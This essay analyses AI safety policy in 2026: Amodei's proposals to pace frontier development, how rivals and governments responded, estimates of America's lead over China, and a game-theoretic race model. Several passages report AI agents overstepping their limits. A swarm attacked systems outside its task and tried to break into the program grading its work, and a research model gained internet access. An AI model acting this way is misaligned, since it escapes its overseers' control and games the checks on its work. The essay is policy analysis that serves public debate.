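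If competition is the obstacle, the remedy is a rule that binds competitors too. Anthropic accepts this, and writes in its policy that third parties should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic lobbied less for such rules than its own reasoning required. Tegmark told Axios that the labs were to blame for the race because they had spent years stalling regulation that could have restrained it. In defence, Karnofsky says that there was little political support for strong rules and that legislators prefer to require what companies already do. If he is right about legislators, the companies still bear some of the responsibility, because a safeguard that no lab will adopt first is unlikely to become law.

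## The call of September 2026 to slow AI development, and its conditions about China

From June 2026, Amodei asked the US government for rules that would bind Anthropic's competitors too. In September he called on the whole industry to slow down, eight months after writing that stopping was untenable. But he said American labs should slow only as far as their lead over China allows.

### From safety tests to a slower pace

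In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may fly. He wanted a qualified third party to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that presented unacceptable risks. In January he had wanted more evidence of danger before asking for binding rules. By June he thought Claude Mythos Preview had provided that evidence for hacking, and that biological risks might soon follow.

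These rules would have let the government block a model only from deployment onward, so they would have restricted what labs could release but not how fast labs improved their models.

In the same essay, Amodei restated the case for staying ahead of China. He wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He still proposed a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to its adversaries, but members would now also have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The Cold War comparison in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* fits the denial of chips, although Amodei would eventually admit any country that met the coalition's standards.

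Pressure on the labs rose sharply in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither it nor OpenAI, where he had also worked, was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quoted him accusing both companies of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had about 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. According to *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. AI workers also petitioned for a slower pace.

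Amodei published his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He attributes his change of mind to two other developments. One is recursive self-improvement, which he says has made AI advance "drastically faster" since about the summer, at Anthropic and elsewhere. He fears AI could advance too fast for people to understand and control the models.

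The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual agents for the success of the group, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

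Amodei does not explain how he arrived at 6 to 12 months. The incident still comes closer than anything before it to the convincing demonstration of danger he had asked for in early 2025, because the agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

### Three steps and one commitment

By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Companies would not stop training. He proposes three steps:

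1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives an outside team, such as METR, roughly the access an employee has. The team checks whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess how the lab trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
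3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

On 12 September, Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators. That goes well beyond its February policy, which required outside review in narrow cases, and it would make a slowdown possible to verify, but it would not slow development. Anthropic asked others to help it do that. Coordination among the labs would slow development, but Amodei says that some forms of it are legally difficult and need government support. A global agreement would need Beijing's participation.

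Amodei also says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

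This reasoning gives the extra time a definite use, which Anthropic's 2025 submissions to the government had not done. But next year's models will be even more informative, so a lab could always argue for waiting one more generation before it slows down. The usefulness of current models therefore cannot determine when to slow down, and Amodei's case for acting now depends on the danger from self-improvement and the swarm.

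### Differential development with a limit

Amodei's central claim is very close to differential technological development. He wants labs to slow "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that risk prevention can keep up, and he wants Anthropic to redouble its safety work. Bostrom's 2002 recommendation had the same two parts. OpenAI's 2023 ratio was a looser test, since a lab could meet it while accelerating its capabilities work.

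It is less clear how much slower development would be. Amodei writes that "progress will still seem fast", and he is measuring from a rate that has just gone up. If AI was advancing twice as fast in September 2026 as a year earlier, labs could slow down by a third and still move 33% faster than in 2025.

He departs from Bostrom's principle in what he says about China. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that any slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects that are not slowing down will pull ahead. So he would put safety before capability only as long as America stays ahead of China.

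Amodei thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous whether or not Chinese labs can control their models. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that if they avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

The length of the lead therefore limits how much time the plan can add for safety work. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. After a year the two are level, at a point the Americans would otherwise have reached six months earlier, and the Americans cannot slow down again without falling behind. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but in May Anthropic had put the American lead at "at least several months". To gain that time within his own limit, American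 labs would need the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic expected from tighter controls, and they would have to use nearly all of it. That would leave the two countries almost level, the situation he had described to Schneider as the worst for safety.

This is presumably why Amodei, in an essay about slowing down, also asks the government to hold China back. According to Shultz, he recommends selling China neither AI chips nor chipmaking equipment, cracking down on unauthorised distillation, and strengthening security at the labs. Anthropic had asked for much the same in May. The requests make more sense in September, because each month they add to the lead gives labs another month in which they can go more slowly. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial concern and no threat to national security. It is certainly a commercial concern for Anthropic, but if Chinese labs catch up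 by copying American models, it also shortens the time that Amodei wants for safety.

Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what the lead is supposed to be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories, and a lead can vanish with the next release. This matters more for the September plan than for earlier appeals to stay ahead, because the plan uses the lead to set the limit on a slowdown, so the lead has to be measured. Amodei does not say in his three steps who would measure it.

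Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control, yet assuming that it will obey governments when he discusses China. The charge is only partly fair, since Amodei covers both possibilities in a sentence that Bauschard quotes. A better objection is that China might react to a very large American lead. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

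### Rivals agree and the president refuses

Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI lab xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis supported the idea more cautiously, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026). *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and names Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the dissenter.

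It is remarkable that such close competitors agreed on this in public. But Altman's specific promise, like Anthropic's, was about evaluators, and none of these replies committed a lab to slower progress.

President Trump had rejected the idea by 14 September. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Trump said that pacing would give China a competitive advantage, called the premise a "sick conspiracy", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the proposal since. Altman was in a poor position to argue with Trump about China, because OpenAI had told Trump's administration in 2025 that America had to win the race.

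The administration was less hands-off than Trump's posts suggest. In June, by Parekh's account, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. After Trump rejected a slowdown, the White House issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord recommended measures similar to embedded evaluators for the whole industry. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House also took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

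Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, defends Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI, wins". He argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He thinks the plan threatens both. His argument about superintelligence omits Amodei's condition that American labs stop slowing before China overtakes them. A slowdown within that limit still helps China by shrinking the American lead, but it does not put China first.

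His point about open-weight models is harder to answer. China already leads in these models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Nobody can recall a model once users have their own copies, so rules that call for an owner to withdraw a dangerous model would heavily burden American open-weight developers but barely affect Chinese ones. Anthropic itself had listed global distribution as one of four fronts in the competition with China.

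Beijing was no more receptive than Washington, and China's foreign ministry objected to the essay. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, which gives some idea of how a Chinese competitor saw the American labs. Liu expects AI to match his own specialised programming skills within a year. He keeps working on it because he believes other companies would build the same models without him, and writes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap, does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it, and especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced models.

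Liu is one engineer and does not speak for his company, though his post spread widely. Like Amodei, he reasons that if his side slows down, the others will not. But Liu's fear, unlike Amodei's, is that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and a plan that denies China chips while American labs stay ahead will do little to ease it. Smith argued that the Chinese also have to become properly frightened of AI. Liu already was, though he feared American control over AI more than losing control to AI.

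Shultz complained that Amodei offered no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about alignment, though in May Anthropic had published some evidence about Chinese labs' precautions. Shultz is more convincing when he disputes that American companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks. OpenAI had just disclosed six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models, and Amodei wrote his essay in response to a swarm of agents that had got out of control.

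### Who should set the pace?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse. But he objects to Amodei as the person making this argument, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a note on his article, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks, and that METR has no such power.

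Amodei gave his critics an argument when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every lab slows equally, the leader keeps its lead, and by Karpf's account the leader was Anthropic. The proposal may still be right, but Amodei's interest in it is a good reason to have somebody else decide how fast the labs may go. Karpf's point about penalties also applies fully to the September version, in which Anthropic had promised access but nobody could yet enforce anything. Amodei had called on governments to require the same access from other labs, and at the end of November he explained what he wanted them to enforce.

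### A speed limit in law

Part 2, published on 30 November, outlines possible legislation in five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess a frontier model's risks whenever they begin to train it or to use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier lab has to give the access that Anthropic had promised voluntarily.
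- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A lab waits before it uses a much more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- **Pacing.** The government stops labs from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

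Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training and internal use, not only releases, which closes the gap in his June proposal. The most original part is the speed limit, a waiting period of some weeks before a new model can help build the next one. During that time, researchers keep using the previous model and can examine the new one. Amodei describes a spectrum from AI that filters training data, which labs have used for years, to AI that builds its own successor without any human understanding, which he thinks no company should attempt. A waiting period slows the cycle of models helping to build their successors without requiring anyone to define where on this spectrum the danger begins.

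The pacing principle resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, except that the government would impose it on every lab. A rule for every lab fits Anthropic's reason for withdrawing the promise, which was that a lab achieves little by stopping alone. Until Congress acts, no such rule binds Anthropic or its American competitors.

In the meantime, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period and delayed a large training run by six weeks. Amodei also opposed two of OpenAI's 2025 requests. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability for harm. Both positions would burden Anthropic, which is relevant to Karpf's complaint.

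Amodei still rejects a pause. He calls it "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that, he says, "we would stop". Taken literally, this promise is broader than anything in the company's February policy, because it doesn't depend on what competitors do. But Anthropic itself would decide whether it still believed AI could be built safely, and Amodei doesn't say what finding would change that belief.

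He also denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", although the safety-first case has often sounded like that. He wants Anthropic to lead by example, so that other labs copy its practices to attract staff and customers. Yet he still thinks democracies must build powerful AI before China does, even if Anthropic need not build it before OpenAI.

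According to Mowshowitz, Amodei briefly answers the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, which would tighten chip controls.

### Weeks, months or years

The next day, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time the speed limit would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports how far the limit would delay two milestones in the group's model. All the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

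| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all labs | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer period is generous, because it assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The six-week delay to Anthropic's training run gains even less time. Lifland's group estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

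The mathematician Olle Häggström objected that 14 days is trivial, and on these figures he is right about the size of the effect. Lifland calls it "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the method before anyone needs a longer version. Amodei similarly describes it as an experiment.

The waiting period Amodei proposed in November would gain perhaps two to five months, far less than the extra year or two he hoped for in September. He could reply that an agency may extend the wait, and that the pacing principle could hold a model back for much longer. Both replies depend on officials being willing to use those powers while China continues developing AI, even though two to five months would already use up much of a lead of several months.

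Lifland mainly objects that even a year or two would not be enough. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", and he says little in the second essay about international coordination. Lifland thinks that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China" while trying to slow China down.

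That fallback is almost exactly Amodei's plan. The two disagree about what to try first and, more fundamentally, about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs one or two more years, Amodei's limit may be workable, provided that export controls lengthen the lead. If it needs ten, no proposed lead would be long enough. The only reason either essay gives for thinking one or two years would be enough is that current models are good to study. Lifland's figure is also a judgment, but a mistake would do less harm in his case, because his pause could end early if alignment proved easy. His plan does risk China using the pause to catch up before negotiations fail.

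### What OpenAI and the two governments did

Between the two essays, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. OpenAI had promised in its Charter to stop only for a safety-conscious rival, but this time it stopped because of its own model. An eleven-day pause is far too short to test Amodei's claim that a pause is infeasible, though it weakens the idea that a lab can't stop alone at all.

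The talks between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November bear on the third step of Amodei's plan. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control". This was a somewhat better start than Amodei had predicted in January, when he expected real cooperation with China only on biological weapons. But neither side announced a limit on development or a way to verify one, so a lab deciding in December how fast to go could not count on Chinese restraint.

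Amodei's outline also needed Congress to act. According to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, the outline met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. The Democrats were more open to regulation and were due to take control of both houses in January, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that the White House might resist whatever they passed.

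### How the two essays answer the five questions

Across the two essays, Amodei gives reasons for building AI at all (its benefits and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian powers) and for staying ahead of China, but none for building it fast. In 2024 he wanted democracies to gain their advantage partly by "scaling quickly". By September 2026 he was calling it reckless to build too fast, and he wanted the lead to come from holding China back.

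Both essays treat safety as a goal. They also treat it as a limit on capability, which Anthropic's earlier statements about China had not done. But American labs may slow down only while they remain ahead of China. The lead is meant to give them time for alignment research in the September essay and for precautions in the November one. Amodei also still wants the lead for military security.

The documents of 2025 did not state when Anthropic would slow down, and the answer given in January 2026 was very cautious. In September, Amodei called for slowing down immediately, together with the other labs, and only as far as the lead over China allowed. By the end of November, the only steps Anthropic had taken on its own were a 14-day wait and the delay of one training run.

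He wants more from government than in any earlier essay: mandatory tests, the power to block training, a legal waiting period, tighter chip controls and talks with China. Only the chip controls fall on China alone. The others would bind Anthropic too, which returns to what he told the Senate in 2023. Both essays make the extended case more explicitly than the May paper did, because they say how American labs should use their lead. They also make the decision to stop using it up depend on a comparison with China, and nobody has yet agreed how to make that comparison.

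## Whether a national lead buys time for safety

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that American labs should slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. His plan depends on using a national lead as time for safety research, an idea he had put to the Senate in 2023 and to Schneider in 2025. This idea joins the safety-first case to the national-security case, and it has four premises:

1. Democracies can build a lead over China in AI and keep it.
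2. A country with a lead can afford more caution than a country in a close race.
3. The leading country will actually spend its lead on safety.
4. Seeking the lead does not itself make the race more dangerous.

The argument needs all four, though the last is a matter of degree. A somewhat more dangerous race might still be worth running if the lead gained a lot of time.

### How far ahead the United States is

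Most people who estimate the lead agree that the United States is ahead, but they disagree about how far. Epoch AI compares the best models from each country on an index of general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's testing body, estimated the lag of DeepSeek's V4 Pro in a similar way, The Decoder reported. Two other figures are informed judgements, one from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, and one from the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

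| Source | Period | What it compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Each country's best models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, in The Decoder | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Sacks, in Axios | June 2026 | The two countries overall | 6 to 9 months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | Each country's leading labs | 6 to 9 months |
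| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | The best Chinese open-weight model and the best public models | 93 days |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the gap is measured. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A government that used this figure to decide how far American labs could slow down would have allowed them about 45% more time in December than in November, even though China's ability to build models had not changed.

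The choice of tests matters just as much. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng asks why American models have pulled ahead again. He discusses a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro came 12th with 47. The firm had introduced harder tests in late October, and under the old ones the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world. Qi thinks the new tests are better because they put more weight on long, difficult tasks in software and science.

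Stanford's AI Index made the strongest claim in the other direction, that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), the index found that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. A small percentage gap can still represent months of work. On the scale Raschka uses, Kimi's 337 points are only 8% below the leader's 368.

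For a safety argument, the lead in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lead, and it may be larger. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint American and British test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. All these comparisons omit unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the security specialist Alex Stamos told Axios that it would be arrogant to assume Chinese labs have nothing better than what they publish.

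Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in 2025, a country with a seventh of the compute should be about 17 months behind. Current estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models are about half that or less. Copying may explain part of the difference, and American companies may also lose some of their advantage because they need many of their chips to serve customers.

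The United States has therefore kept a lead for about three years, which supports the first premise. But current estimates of its size are all shorter than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for.

### What export controls have done to the lead

The labs that want a longer lead expect export controls to provide it. The broad American controls date from October 2022, so Epoch AI's record covers only the period of restrictions. A policy that steadily deprived Chinese labs of compute should have widened the gap over that period. CAISI says the gap is growing. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having a political agenda and points to independent measurements in which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

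If the gap stays constant, export controls may have done little, or they may have held back a country that would otherwise have caught up. Nobody can observe what China would have done with unlimited chips, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. More recently, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, and listed both export controls and a crackdown on distillation as sources of pressure. Because the two policies overlap, a wider gap would not show which one had worked.

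Qi credits China's earlier progress to better algorithms, model designs and training efficiency, which let its labs come close to the frontier with much less compute. He suspects that recursive self-improvement is becoming more important than chips or distillation. If he is right, the American lead could grow without further controls. But American labs would give up part of that advantage under the speed limit that Amodei proposed in November.

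The main argument against controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, reports that Beijing responded to them by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, expanding its tax incentives, and announcing a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. But that fund was the third in a decade, and Beijing had set up the first two before the October 2022 controls. The controls gave China another reason to pursue a policy it already had. How much faster it moved as a result is unknown, and the answer matters most if powerful AI arrives later than the labs expect.

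Controls may also change what Chinese companies try to do. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. If so, a lead in the most capable model is a weaker guide to who is ahead overall, and Chinese companies could gain ground elsewhere while remaining months behind on the indexes.

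### How long a lead would last if labs slowed down

All the estimates so far describe two countries developing AI at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that planning a slowdown requires knowing what the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide China's capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from Chinese compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models.

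The division matters because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows. If American labs were six months ahead and halved their speed while Chinese labs kept to full speed, the American labs would gain six months for safety. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, Chinese labs would slow to three-quarters of their old speed. They would then take two years to catch up, and the American labs would gain twelve months for safety.

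The second figure is probably too generous, because Chinese labs could keep copying existing models until they caught up with them, and smuggled chips would work as fast as before. But the calculation shows why distillation matters to a plan like Amodei's. tilmanr and Schaeffer single it out because it plausibly contributes a lot and is relatively easy to fix.

### When a leader can afford to be careful

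The second premise seems intuitive, since a runner who is far ahead can slow down without losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it mathematically and also shows when a lead is not enough.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each team has three relevant quantities:

- **Capability** is how good the team is at building AI.
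- **Safety level**, from 0 to 1, is how many precautions the team chooses to take. It is also the probability that the team's AI works as intended if the team wins. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
- **Enmity**, from 0 to 1, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it does not care who succeeds. At 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's enmity toward that rival.

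Suppose that all teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's safety level *s*, its lead in capability over the runner-up Δ, and the enmity *e*. The runner-up starts Δ behind, so it can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with a probability just under *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the runner-up's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting corners to overtake the leader is therefore worthwhile only if

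*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, before the runner-up has any reason to overtake it. It will not choose a lower level, because a safer project is more likely to succeed. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader chooses 1 if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, and Δ/*e* otherwise. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

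With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.05 whether or not it overtakes the leader, so it gains nothing by reducing its own safety to get ahead. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.5, and doing both makes the project completely safe.

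The model supports the premise that a leader can be cautious, but how cautious depends on the runner-up's enmity, meaning how much it minds losing. The labs' papers on China discuss at length how to increase the lead. They discuss enmity much less, although Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits with countries that join his coalition would reduce enmity if those countries believed him.

### The nearest rival may be American

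The lead in the formula is the leader's distance from the second-best team, in any country. Suppose an American lab leads, a Chinese lab is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.8, and another American lab is only 0.02 behind with an enmity of 0.2. If the Chinese lab were the only rival, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.25. With the other American lab as the only rival, it could maintain only 0.1, because that lab is so close, even though it is much friendlier. A national lead helps in this example only if American labs can agree, or be required by law, to take the same precautions.

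Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams generally raises the risk of disaster when all teams know each other's capabilities, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities vary at random between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 0.8, their formula gives a 75% chance of disaster with two teams and about 88% with five.

Their most surprising result is that, with two teams and the same numbers, the chance of disaster is 75% if everybody knows every team's capability but 62.5% if nobody knows any team's, even their own. A leader that could not see how close its rivals were would not cut corners on safety out of fear that its lead was narrow. This is a problem for any plan that limits a slowdown to the size of the lead. Officials have to measure the lead to apply the limit, but publishing that it is narrow may put more pressure on the labs.

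### What the model leaves out

The model's numbers illustrate a relationship and are not forecasts. A lead of 0.2 does not correspond to any number of months, and nobody has measured China's enmity or Anthropic's.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Every team has the same enmity toward every other, information about capabilities is either perfect or absent, and the teams settle on their safety levels immediately instead of reacting to each other over time. They also fix each team's capability in advance, so no team can invest in a longer lead, steal an AI model or deny chips to a rival. They assume a single race with one winner, whereas real labs release model after model and may learn from small failures before a large one becomes possible, which makes the real contest safer in that respect.

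The model also assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its project is, which makes it more optimistic than reality. A lab that wrongly believes its AI is safe could take too few precautions even with an enormous lead. The model does not estimate how much time alignment needs, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about.

### Will the leader spend its lead on safety?

In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety because the model includes no other use for it. A real company can use a lead to win customers or train a better model, and a government may want to use it for military superiority. Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, in which the American lead is still growing, shows how easily these uses can take priority over safety.

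American labs have already had a lead over China that they could have used for safety work. Epoch AI estimates that China was at least four months behind from 2023 to late 2025. Yet Epoch AI's data also show that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four major models within four weeks at the end of 2025: GPT-5.1 on 13 November, Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. This suggests that competition at home affected the labs' schedules more than their lead over China did, though it does not prove that they skimped on testing.

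Amodei could answer that extra time was less useful then, because earlier models taught researchers little about alignment, and that a sensible leader saves its lead until dangerous models arrive. That is a fair defence of past decisions, but it also means that labs have to slow down when AI is most valuable to them and their governments. Anthropic's 14-day wait in late 2026 used about 15% of the 93 days that Raschka measured.

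A country with a lead in compute could also put its extra compute into safety instead of slowing down and letting its rival catch up. If the United States has seven times China's compute, American labs could in principle match all the compute China uses for capabilities with one-seventh of their own chips, and use the rest for safety research and ordinary customers. But no lab has proposed such a division, and each would want assurance that its American competitors would keep to it. It would also work badly if Chinese labs could steal or copy the results.

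Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, doubt that a country will use its lead carefully if it believes it is in a race. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations use the supposed race with China to justify lower safety standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. They compare AI with nuclear power. During the arms race with the Soviet Union, the engineer Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop methods for deciding how much risk the public should accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

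Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and leave society to decide which ones are acceptable. Khlaaf and West object that AI developers now do both. This matters for a "democratic" lead because companies now mostly decide whether to use it for safety. Khlaaf and West add that lower standards could weaken the United States, since an adversary could exploit unreliable AI in American armed forces and infrastructure.

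Their history can also support the labs' argument, because it shows that a country can set strict safety limits while competing with a dangerous rival. But the United States could delay a power station without falling behind in nuclear weapons, whereas the models that need safety tests are the same ones on which the AI competition depends. Starr's limit therefore does not show that a government will enforce public standards when doing so would reduce its lead.

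### Does calling AI a race create one?

In an article written a month after Altman's 2024 appeal for democratic AI, Werner describes a feedback loop. Labs tell Washington that the country with the best AI will gain a permanent advantage over all others. Chinese leaders hear this too, and if they believe it, they have strong reasons to catch up as fast as they can, or to stop the leading country by disrupting chip production or moving against Taiwan. American companies can then point to China's behaviour as proof that they were right.

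She thinks the danger is real. She shares the belief that AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage, and she does not want China to reach parity. But she objects that the language of existential competition makes the worst outcomes more likely. She would prefer cooperation that gives other countries access to frontier models on secure hardware, so they have less reason to fear exclusion.

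One reply is that the United States and China are competing regardless of what the labs say. Years before Altman's article, China had announced that it aimed to lead in AI by 2030, and the United States imposed its broad chip controls in 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic still spoke mainly about safety. By September 2026, executives had been using softer language for a few months, and Amodei and Altman were calling for a slower pace. The two countries were still racing even as both voiced concerns about the technology, according to Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

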